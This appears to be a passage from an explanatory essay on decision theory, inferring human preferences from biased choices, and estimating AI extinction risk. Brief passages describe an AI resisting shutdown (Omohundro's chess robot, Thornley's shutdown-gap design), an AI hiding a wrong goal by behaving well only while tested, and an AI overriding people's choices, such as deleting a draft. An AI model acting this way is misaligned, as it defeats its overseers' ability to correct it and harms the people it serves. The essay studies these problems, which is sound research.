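Thornley focused on the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose a woman can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. It probably wouldn't, so she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

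A trader could try to exploit the gap by offering her the album in exchange for the egg and a dollar, and then offering the egg alone in exchange for the album. She has no preference against either trade, so she might accept both and lose a dollar. But she doesn't have to accept, and she can protect herself by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After trading away the egg and the dollar, she would refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. Thornley showed that an agent who can foresee the available trades can follow this policy without ever acting against its preferences. No trader can exploit the gaps in such an agent's preferences, even though it doesn't maximise expected utility.

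The policy works less neatly for the shopper. Once she has given up A, she can't choose C under the policy, because she prefers A to C. But she also prefers C to B, so she would have to act against one of her preferences.

One commenter replied that a trader could move an agent across the gaps in its preferences in whatever direction completed a circle, since the agent wouldn't object. Another answered that an agent that doesn't want to lose money would object, and could avoid the loss by following Thornley's policy. A better reply was that an agent following the policy will eventually act as if its preferences are complete. After trading the egg and the dollar for the album, the woman will always act as if she prefers the album to the egg. But if the trader had made his offers in a different order, she might have ended up acting as if she preferred the egg, and we can't use the theorems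 to predict which preference she will seem to have.

Other commenters thought Thornley was quibbling, because many theorems connect some kind of loss with some kind of inconsistency. He answered that none of these theorems supports the conclusion about advanced AI, and he is right about the logic. The question matters in practice because Thornley hopes to design an AI with a gap in its preferences between being shut down and staying on, so that it has no reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button.

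Predicting behaviour from coherence is also difficult because some utility function will fit anything an agent does, given enough freedom to say what it values. If the shopper enjoys changing her order, her $3 was well spent and she is maximising her utility after all. Rohin Shah used this argument in one of the posts listed in AI Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* to show that coherence doesn't imply the pursuit of goals in any ordinary sense. Katja Grace replied in another that coherence arguments still imply a force towards pursuing goals.

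Omohundro's warning about the chess robot is easier to defend than his theorem because it assumes much less. The robot only has to prefer winning and understand that it can't win while it is off; its other preferences could be circular.

### Do larger language models make fewer textbook errors?

Language models let researchers compare weaker and stronger reasoners on the same tests. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated models such as GPT-4o and Llama 2 using questionnaires, tests and games from six fields. The biases tested included base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy, framing effects, overconfidence, the sunk cost fallacy and the gambler's fallacy. Overall, the models scored as highly rational, and larger models scored higher. The models also did better on realistic problems than on abstract ones.

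This is some evidence that greater capability makes models more coherent, at least on tests of this kind. But the models learn from text that includes decades of writing about these biases. A larger model may avoid the conjunction fallacy because it has learned about the Linda problem, and still make the same mistake in an unfamiliar setting. By late 2026, these models were also well behind the best ones.

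The scoring shows how hard it is to say what rational behaviour is. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Zhou and colleagues count betrayal as rational when the game has a fixed number of rounds, as game theory does, but give higher scores to groups that cooperate when the game goes on indefinitely. A model that always cooperates would therefore look irrational in the fixed-length games and rational in the indefinite ones.

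### Human errors in a nearly optimal learner

A learner can also make human-like errors because it is well adapted to the world. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) had a language model generate about 10,000 realistic problems in which one quantity predicts another, such as calories eaten and body weight. About 75% of the relationships were straight lines, most of them rising. They then trained a neural network to learn new relationships of this kind from a few examples, a method they call ecologically rational meta-learned inference (ERMI). The network learned from the answers given in the problems, without data on how people had answered.

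The network nevertheless had many of the same difficulties as people. It learned rising lines better than falling ones, with average squared errors of 0.53 and 0.93 respectively, and it found cyclical patterns hard. Its predictions beyond the range of its examples were too low, as people's are. In an experiment where people drew the curve they thought lay behind a set of points, the network's curves were closer to theirs than those of a similar network trained on assumptions hand-written by researchers. Its average squared error was 0.017 within the range of the points and 0.022 outside it, compared with 0.026 and 0.042 for the other network.

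These errors are a side effect of expectations that are usually right. If most relationships between quantities in the world are positive, a learner that expects a positive one will need fewer examples to get most of them right, but will do worse when an experimenter picks a negative one. A more capable learner would have no reason to give up this expectation unless its environment changed.

This supports Gigerenzer's view that errors in the laboratory can come from a good fit with the environment outside it. But the network approximates the best possible Bayesian inference, so the result doesn't support his claim that people achieve this fit with simple rules. It is also uncertain whether the problems reflect the world. Jagadish and colleagues compared them with real data sets and found similar patterns, but a language model learns from what people write, so the problems may reflect human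 expectations as well as facts.

### Do stronger models fail more consistently?

If advanced AIs become coherent optimisers, then an AI with the wrong goal should fail in the same way every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether language models fail like this. They were working in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into bias and variance, using the formula that explains why simple rules can predict well. Here, bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. They define

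error-incoherence = variance ÷ total error

Suppose the right answer is 10. One model always outputs 12, so its squared error is 4 and its error-incoherence is 0. Another outputs 9 half the time and 11 the other half, so its squared error is 1 and its error-incoherence is 1. The second model is more accurate, but its error-incoherence is higher because all of its error is variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate.

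The effect of model size was less clear. On easy general-knowledge questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, that share stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

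Hägele and colleagues take this to suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for goals that people train into an AI by mistake, which they think deserve relatively more attention. Averaging several answers to a question easily removed some of the variance without changing the bias, but an AI acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

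Critics objected to almost every step. LessWrong user RobertM argued in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* (2026) that larger models had the same or a smaller share of variance in most of the experiments. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the extra variance in the main result may come from the questions rather than the models, because a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers seem plausible than a short one.

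Hägele and colleagues accepted in the comments that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and that some of their writing had overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. In their revised summary, they call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent. They still defended the finding about longer reasoning, which is better supported than the one about intelligence.

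The confusion matters because their measure is unrelated to the coherence in Omohundro's argument. The shopper follows her rule every time, so her choices have no variance, yet anyone can take her money. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can avoid exploitation only by choosing at random, so a perfect player's choices would vary from one game to the next. A model could become more coherent in Omohundro's sense while variance made up a larger share of its errors.

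RobertM also pointed out that an AI hiding a wrong goal would behave well during testing. One of the researchers replied that such an AI would count as having high bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true once the AI acts on its goal, but it would do so only after the test.

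## Can an AI learn what people want without knowing which choices are mistakes?

If nobody can write down what humans value, an AI might infer it from what they do. But people's choices differ from their wishes when they make mistakes, so the AI needs some idea of which choices are mistakes. If it treats sound mental shortcuts as errors, it will "correct" people against their own interests.

### Fred and the two boxes

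In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", because Fred would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. He proposes that a superintelligent AI should follow humanity's volition, meaning what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree.

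The diamond is an easy case because everyone knows what Fred wants. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. A look inside Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve but believes hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky excludes the murder from Fred's volition because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

Yudkowsky treats a choice as a mistake if the person would disown it after learning more and reflecting. This standard doesn't come from probability theory, and it leaves room for heuristics. Someone who learned that a rule of thumb predicts better than careful analysis could keep using the rule after any amount of thought. In a mailing-list message, *Collective Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky denied that humans maximise expected utility. He wanted the AI to work out what extrapolated humanity would decide, which is a broader question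 than what humanity would want.

But the AI has to choose which changes to make to its model of Fred. Even to add knowledge, it must distinguish the beliefs it should correct from the wishes it should keep. When a reader suggested that a few wise people might have the best vision, Yudkowsky replied that the AI can learn what "wiser" means only from people's judgment of wisdom. He hoped to start by adding knowledge and thinking time, and then ask the improved people what wisdom is.

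### A shopper who always buys the brand she knows

Suppose a woman always pays $5 for batteries of a brand she recognises, though the shop also sells an unknown brand for $3. A good pack is worth $8 to her and a dud is worth nothing. Of the packs from the known brand, 90% are good. Her habit has at least three explanations:

| Explanation | Good packs from unknown brand | Pleasure in a familiar name | Value of known brand, minus price | Value of unknown brand, minus price |
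|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 80% | $0 | $2.20 | $3.40 |
| Sound rule | 50% | $0 | $2.20 | $1.00 |
| Taste | 80% | $4 | $6.20 | $3.40 |

When a shopper picks the battery brand she recognizes, a psychologist looking for biases might suspect an error. Gigerenzer might suspect that she is using the recognition heuristic in a market where good batteries become well known. An AI could find out which of them is right by testing the batteries. But the tests can't show whether she is making an error or likes the familiar name, because those explanations differ only in what she wants.

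The AI needs to know this before it can shop for her. Suppose it finds a pack from an unfamiliar brand that it knows is good, which would be worth $8 − $3 = $5 to someone who only wants working batteries. If she was following a sound rule, she should be glad to switch, since even a good pack of the known brand would be worth only $3 to her, but if she likes the familiar name, she should stay with it. An AI that assumed she already knew the quality of both brands might conclude that she was paying extra because she liked the name, and keep buying the expensive batteries.

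### Why watching for longer doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put the problem in general terms. They describe a person as a set of values, called a reward function, and a planner that turns values into actions, including all the person's biases:

behaviour = planner(values)

The AI sees only the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any values fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner, meaning a way of turning values into behaviour. The proof is short, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the values are. They also assume that the AI can already predict everything the person will do, so it has nothing left to learn by watching.

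When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the values, and found that three absurd explanations are among the simplest. The shopper might want nothing and buy the known brand anyway. She might value each of her actions for its own sake and choose perfectly. Or she might hate each of her actions and always choose the worst one available.

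Each of these explanations needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code. Any explanation that fits her behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so none can be much shorter. A realistic explanation probably has to be longer, because it must also specify her biases, such as how much an arbitrary number changes what she will pay for chocolate and why the number affects what she will pay for wine less.

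Choosing the simplest explanation also can't show an AI whether a person wants something or its opposite. If someone wants working batteries and is fairly good at getting them, her behaviour fits equally well with wanting duds and being bad at getting those. Programs for the two explanations would be about the same length, but an AI that acted on the second would buy her duds.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, and they support this with informal arguments, not a proof. Their results also require a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. But the argument about mirror images doesn't depend on the conjecture and is enough to show that simplicity can't identify what people want.

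People work out what others want every day, and they often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable, and that an AI would need some of these too. Yudkowsky's AI might have a complete readout of Fred's brain, which would probably rule out the absurd explanations, but it would still need an assumption to favor Fred's moral belief over his hatred.

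### Writing the biases into the model

Researchers in this field usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often than worse ones and otherwise err at random. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that this is unrealistic for a limited mind, because a person would need to know the exact value of every option to make errors at the rate the assumption implies. An AI that relies on this assumption would also misread people who make the same mistake repeatedly, such as a smoker who wishes to quit.

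*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) added false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting to the model. In a simple version of hyperbolic discounting, people divide the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until they get it. They prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which they value at $55 (110 ÷ 2). They also prefer $110 in 31 days (110 ÷ 32 = $3.44) to $100 in 30 days (100 ÷ 31 = $3.23), but when the thirtieth day arrives, they switch to the $100.

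Someone may set out for a vegetarian café, pass a doughnut shop and give in. Evans and colleagues gave a model that included discounting three episodes in which a person chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the café, while a model without discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% judged that the person preferred the café. This is weak support for the first model, because the margin of error was seven percentage points, which includes an even split.

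The model also makes the normative assumption that the person's real preference is the undiscounted one. It therefore treats the original plan to go to the café as what the person really wants, rather than the desire for a doughnut once they are outside the shop. Most dieters would probably agree, but the observations don't require this interpretation.

### Learning the biases from data

Nobody can list every human bias in advance, and assuming the wrong one can be harmful. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An AI that assumed the bias was hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

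Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead. They simulated agents moving around a grid in search of rewards, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted. A neural network learned how the agents planned and then inferred what they valued. The score was the share of the maximum reward that an AI would earn for an agent by acting on the inferred values:

| How the AI modelled the agents | Average score |
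|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from tasks where it knew the agent's values | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner, starting from near-rationality | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Learning worked only when the researchers supplied some of the agents' values or assumed the agents were mostly sensible.

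The neural network also introduced errors of its own. For a perfectly rational agent, an exact planning method scored 98%, while the two successful learning methods scored about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases. But the exact method scored only about 9% when the agent made random errors, so its advantage depended on researchers knowing in advance what kind of agent they were studying.

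All the agents were simulations, and each planned the same way in every task. Shah and colleagues doubted that people do this, because people may have "domain-specific heuristics". Gigerenzer makes the same claim in his theory of the adaptive toolbox. If he is right, an AI that learned how someone shops for batteries could not assume that they choose a doctor the same way.

Errors can sometimes make values easier to infer. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan describe a situation in which a rational person would stay away from a dangerous hole whatever they wanted, so an observer can't infer their goals from their caution. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which reward they prefer. But the observer has to know that the person is an optimist.

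### Treating people as resource-rational

Another approach is to assume that people make good use of limited time and attention. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) calls this "inverse resource rationality". *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) applies it by modeling people as simplifying a problem before planning, rather than as noisily rational.

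*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who pay attention to an object only if it is likely to matter enough to their plans. Drivers also have habits of attention from past experience. Someone from North Dakota may have learned to watch for ice, while someone from southern California may have learned to ignore it. If the Californian drives over ice on a trip north, a method that assumes full attention could infer that they don't mind skidding, whereas the paper's method could infer that they didn't take the ice into account.

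This is close to ecological rationality, since ignoring ice is a good habit in the place where the driver learned it. The method recovered the habits of 1,000 simulated drivers with mixed success. It was better at detecting a tendency to ignore traffic cones than a tendency to ignore parked cars, because the penalty for hitting a car was so high that drivers usually paid attention to cars despite the habit. But Banerjee and colleagues gave the method the drivers' goals, so it had to infer only their biases, whereas an AI learning human values would have to infer both.

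Armstrong and Mindermann considered explaining biases as the best use of limited computation in our ancestors' environments. They thought this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they objected that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

### Does training on human feedback have the same problem?

Developers train many language models on human feedback. People see two answers and choose the better one, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) notes that this method assumes people choose rationally and in line with their long-term aims.

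Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows that the same ambiguity arises here. In Xing's model, each choice depends on three things:

log-odds of choosing an answer = default tendency + attention × real difference in value

People may split evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that hardly anyone notices. The usual method infers a small difference in value in both cases. Xing proved that any set of values fits the choices, given suitable defaults and levels of attention, so collecting more choices of the same kind doesn't help.

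The method can even rank a worse answer above a better one that most people prefer. Suppose A is the best answer, B is second and C is worst. Suppose also that about 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C because C's flaw is obvious next to B. The reward model has to give each answer a single score, and the scores that best fit these preferences put B above A.

Chatbot Arena is a site where people compare the answers of language models. Xing found cycles in its votes that were too large to be sampling noise. No single set of scores can reproduce such cycles, so the usual model is wrong for these votes. Uneven attention could cause the cycles, but so could people weighing different qualities in different comparisons, like the shopper who switched between price and quality.

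Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tried to correct for bias in the feedback. A language model estimated how likely each choice was to reflect a cognitive bias, and the reward model gave less weight to choices with higher estimates. The researchers constructed training data in which three quarters of the choices favoured the biased answer. Before this training, a model answered 42.4% of test questions correctly. It answered about 1.7% correctly after ordinary training on these data, and 67.6% with the correction.

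This is a large improvement, but "right" here means the answer that the data sets count as unbiased. The method also depended on how well the judge could recognise each bias. The model's score rose by over 80 percentage points where the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point where the judge was less than 55% accurate. The experiment therefore shows that developers can remove errors from feedback once they know which choices are errors.

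Horter and colleagues acknowledge that heuristics help people decide quickly and that overruling people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They reply that they overrule preferences only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. This defense is reasonable for the conjunction rule, which people violate even when betting real money. It is less reassuring where psychologists disagree about the norm, and it doesn't help with the battery shopper, whose choice has no textbook answer.

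### What ecological rationality can add

Gigerenzer's research could give an AI better guesses about how people plan. The AI could test both noisy rationality and rules such as take-the-best against a person's behaviour. If a woman chooses a flat by rent alone, the AI need not conclude that she doesn't care about noise. She may have compared rents first and stopped once they differed. This would help only to the extent that people use such rules, and the evidence that they do is mixed.

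The research also suggests looking at where someone learned a habit before calling it a bias, as with the Californian driver. It gives the AI a reason to check that its own method would serve the person better before overriding theirs.

But none of this tells the AI what the person's goal is. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) scores a strategy by the reward it earns minus a penalty for the planning it requires, and nobody can calculate that score without knowing what counts as a reward. Ecological rationality has the same limitation. Researchers could say which rule worked best in the contests over German cities because they had set the goal of picking the larger city. To score the shopper's rule, someone must first decide whether her goal is to get the batteries themselves or a familiar brand.

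The AI could ask her, and it would probably learn more from her answer than from another year of receipts. It would still have to decide how far to trust the answer, because what people say about their own values can change with the order of the questions, as Armstrong and Mindermann note.

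## Can probabilities be put on an unprecedented risk?

An AI that shops for batteries can test a few hundred packs of an unknown brand to find out how often they fail, but nobody can measure how often advanced AI would wipe out humanity, because that has never happened and could happen only once. The early AI risk writers took the Bayesian view that any event has a probability, including this one. Gigerenzer's school doubts that probability theory is a valid guide in such a case.

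### Chess, picnics and small worlds

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. People can know probabilities from how something works (a fair die) or from long-run frequencies (house fires). Gigerenzer connects this distinction with a limit that Leonard Savage placed on his own theory of rational choice in 1954. In that theory, people consider every possible state of the world and every consequence of their actions, and then maximise expected utility. Savage compared this to "Look before you leap", and said that nobody could follow it to the letter even when playing chess or planning a picnic.

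Chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible games, so no player or machine can examine them all. A picnic is difficult because nobody can list everything that might happen at one. Gigerenzer therefore limits the axioms of rational choice to small worlds, where every outcome is known. In other situations, he recommends simple heuristics, in line with his stable-world principle.

The danger from AI is more like the picnic than like chess. A faster computer would help a chess player, but it could not list the ways AI might develop or how people might respond.

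Savage drew a milder conclusion than Gigerenzer does. He thought that people who leave later decisions until they arise are choosing a problem small enough for his theory to handle. A planner can do the same by considering only two or three outcomes, knowing that a more detailed analysis might give a different answer.

Gigerenzer's alternative also has a problem here, because nobody can test heuristics for avoiding extinction against each other the way his group could test take-the-best on pairs of cities.

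### Can anyone refuse to bet?

In *Knightian uncertainty* (2014), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, gave the usual Bayesian answer that people have to act whether or not they know the odds. A gambler can walk away from a casino, but in most of life doing nothing is also a choice. Someone who buys no flood insurance because they won't put a probability on a flood is as exposed as someone who buys none because they think a flood is unlikely.

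In this sense people's actions reveal their odds, but only roughly. If a woman refuses to pay $1 for insurance against a $100 loss, she is acting as if the loss is less than 1% likely. Her refusal doesn't show whether she would put the chance at 0.9% or one in a billion, or whether she has any grounds for either estimate.

Soares was arguing with a friend who followed a rule called maximin expected utility. For each action, the friend calculated the expected value under every probability he couldn't rule out, then chose the action whose lowest expected value was highest. Soares invented a game in which this cautious-sounding rule is reckless. A player faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B.

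| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (average: +$3) | Win $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (average: +$5) | Win $10 |

Under the friend's rule, the player assumes the worse box, where drawer A is worth $3 on average and drawer B only $2, and so opens drawer A, even though it loses $1,000 99% of the time. Soares expects most people would open drawer B. The rule guards against uncertainty about which box the player has, but it doesn't limit the risk the player takes on the known odds inside the box.

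Soares thinks caution belongs in the values people attach to outcomes. He would not pay $1,000,000 for a ticket that pays $2,000,001 if a coin has landed heads, because losing a million would hurt him more than winning a million would help. But he would buy that ticket together with a matching one for tails, because the pair guarantees a $1 profit.

This is a good defence of expected utility against one rival, but it doesn't show which probability to use. Soares advises widening the error bars and expecting surprises. He also concedes that his friend's rule may be a useful heuristic for people, who tend to be overconfident, and that turning down bets from strangers is usually wise.

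An experiment supports the second concession. People usually prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, a result called the Ellsberg paradox. Chen points out in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* that in the typical experiment, someone else knows the odds hidden from the subjects. When Chen removed this advantage, subjects preferred the unknown odds. Their usual caution therefore looks like a sensible habit of avoiding better-informed opponents, and that habit is less relevant to a danger nobody understands.

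### A precaution that costs 1

Suppose a government can spend $1 billion to prevent a disaster that would cost $100 billion. The precaution is worth buying if the disaster is more than 1% likely, because doing nothing then costs more than $1 billion on average. The government's advisers give estimates from 0.1% to 20%.

To maximise expected value, the government needs a single probability. If it trusts the lowest estimate, it should do nothing, and if it trusts the highest, it should buy the precaution. If it averages the estimates, the high ones have a large effect even when they get little weight. For example, if an estimate of 0.1% gets 95% of the weight and an estimate of 20% gets 5%, the average is about 1.1%, just enough to justify the precaution.

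Maximin ignores probabilities and picks the option with the least bad worst outcome. Here it picks the precaution, because losing $1 billion is better than losing $100 billion. But it would also justify spending $99 billion to prevent a $100 billion disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. The rule used by Soares's friend is less extreme because it compares the worst average losses, so it would justify spending up to $20 billion.

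*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes a third approach, robust satisficing, which means deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. The choice depends on what the government considers good enough, as the last two rows show (amounts are in billions of dollars).

| Rule | Doing nothing | Buying the precaution | Choice |
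|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at 0.1% | Loses 0.1 on average | Loses 1 | Do nothing |
| Expected value at 20% | Loses 20 on average | Loses 1 | Buy |
| Maximin | Loses 100 at worst | Loses 1 | Buy |
| Robust satisficing, accepting an average loss of 2 | Good enough up to 2% | Good enough at every estimate | Buy |
| Robust satisficing, accepting an average loss of 0.5 | Good enough up to 0.5% | Never good enough | Do nothing |

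### Do robust rules avoid probabilities?

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed a way to apply robust satisficing to long-term policy. They run computer simulations of many possible futures and look for policies that do reasonably well in most of them. In one such study, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, and both together under 1,611 combinations of assumptions.

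Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, worry that this reintroduces probabilities. To say that a policy works in more of the possible futures, someone has to decide how much weight each future gets, which is very similar to deciding how probable it is. The same problem arises if the government asks how much of its advisers' range is high enough to justify the precaution. On an ordinary scale, 95% of the range from 0.1% to 20% is above the break-even point of 1%. On a logarithmic scale, where the distance from 0.1% to 1% equals the distance from 1% to 10%, only 57% is. The evidence doesn't determine which scale to use.

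Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible reply. If the evidence is too poor to make any one probability correct, counting the probabilities that fit the evidence is different from saying how likely each is to be correct. They aren't sure this will persuade people. It also doesn't work when researchers count possible futures instead of probabilities, since exactly one of those futures will happen.

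Mogensen and Thorstad give a reason to count the cases where a policy is good enough instead of those where it is best. Suppose a tax combined with subsidies is best in 60% of cases and a tax alone in 40%. If planners divide the combined policy into a generous version and a modest one, each might be best in only 30%, and the tax alone would then be best most often. Counting the cases where each policy is good enough avoids this problem, provided the standard doesn't depend on which other policies are available. The RAND researchers usually judge a policy by how far it falls short of the best one available. Mogensen and Thorstad think that is wrong for catastrophes, because a runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

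They reach no firm conclusion about the rule. No one can yet cite its record in long-term policy as evidence, because the results are decades away.

*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* treats methods like RAND's as heuristics for institutions, comparable to those in Gigerenzer's toolbox for individuals. The paper also explains why governments may need different tools from individuals. Evolution may have shaped people's shortcuts, but institutions have to learn theirs, and they often face higher stakes. A shopper can sensibly buy the first decent apple, for example, but someone buying an orchard has good reason to compare several. London's planners drew on such methods for the Thames flood defences because climate models could not reliably predict local conditions over the coming century. However, the planners knew how floods happen, whereas nobody has seen an AI catastrophe.

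### "Complete gibberish"

In his 2008 chapter on biases, Yudkowsky recalls once thinking there was a 90% chance that people would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, most likely around 2018. By 2008 the forecast seemed to him "complete gibberish", and he wondered where he had got the numbers.

He objected to the precision of the forecast but still used probabilities. The chapter gives plenty of evidence that people's estimates are too precise. In one study, only 45% of students finished an academic project by the date they had been 99% sure of meeting. Lord Kelvin concluded from several independent calculations that the Earth could not be as much as 40 million years old, but it is more than 100 times that age.

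Whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as AI. By the end of 2025, AI systems could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level, but they could not do most people's jobs. The forecast was not a bad guess, but we can't tell from one forecast whether the method behind it was sound.

In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky had made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky had probably thought about the subject more than anyone else. A record of overconfidence is a good reason to distrust his later numbers, but it doesn't provide a way to correct them.

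Overconfidence is easier to correct in the laboratory. In one experiment that Yudkowsky describes, people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time. Someone who knew nothing would be right half the time, so overconfident answers should move towards 50%. People don't agree on what probability of extinction someone who knew nothing should give, so a reader who thinks a 10% estimate is overconfident can't tell from that alone whether to lower it to 1% or raise it to 30%.

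### Are the estimates good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on these probabilities. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases, as car insurers do. The nearest cases anyone has proposed for extinction by AI include animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, and neither provides much evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Another way is to use a theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer the large ones are. There is no comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop. The remaining option is to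 rely on the forecaster's own judgment, which a good forecasting record might support.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's track record can't help in judging their forecasts of rare events. They compare a forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million danger. They calculate that it could take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better using one common scoring method, or a trillion using another.

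These figures depend on the forecasts covering likely and unlikely events equally. If both forecasters considered only one-in-a-million dangers, the second would expect about ten of every thousand to happen, and almost certainly none would. Such a test could expose exaggeration quite quickly, but it wouldn't show that someone who is good at judging other rare events is good at judging AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk.

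Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied within weeks in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024). She argues that probabilities for long-term or unique events can be useful for policy alongside other tools such as scenario planning, and that they let others track who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree on this last point, since they also favour forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, but they warn that the wording matters. For example, Metaculus put the chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040 at 96%, but the question defined this as doing well in graduate exams.

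Stating probabilities can also reveal disagreements that are hard to see when people describe a risk only in words. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought an optimist's figure should be about a thousand times lower.

### What the forecasting tournament found

The most thorough attempt to collect such estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting things like elections and wars, spent months trying to persuade one another. They gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

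| Group | Lower quarter | Median | Upper quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% or less | 3% | 12% or more |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% or more |

If these were the estimates for the $100 billion disaster, the typical expert would buy the precaution but the typical superforecaster would not. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them to persuade others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

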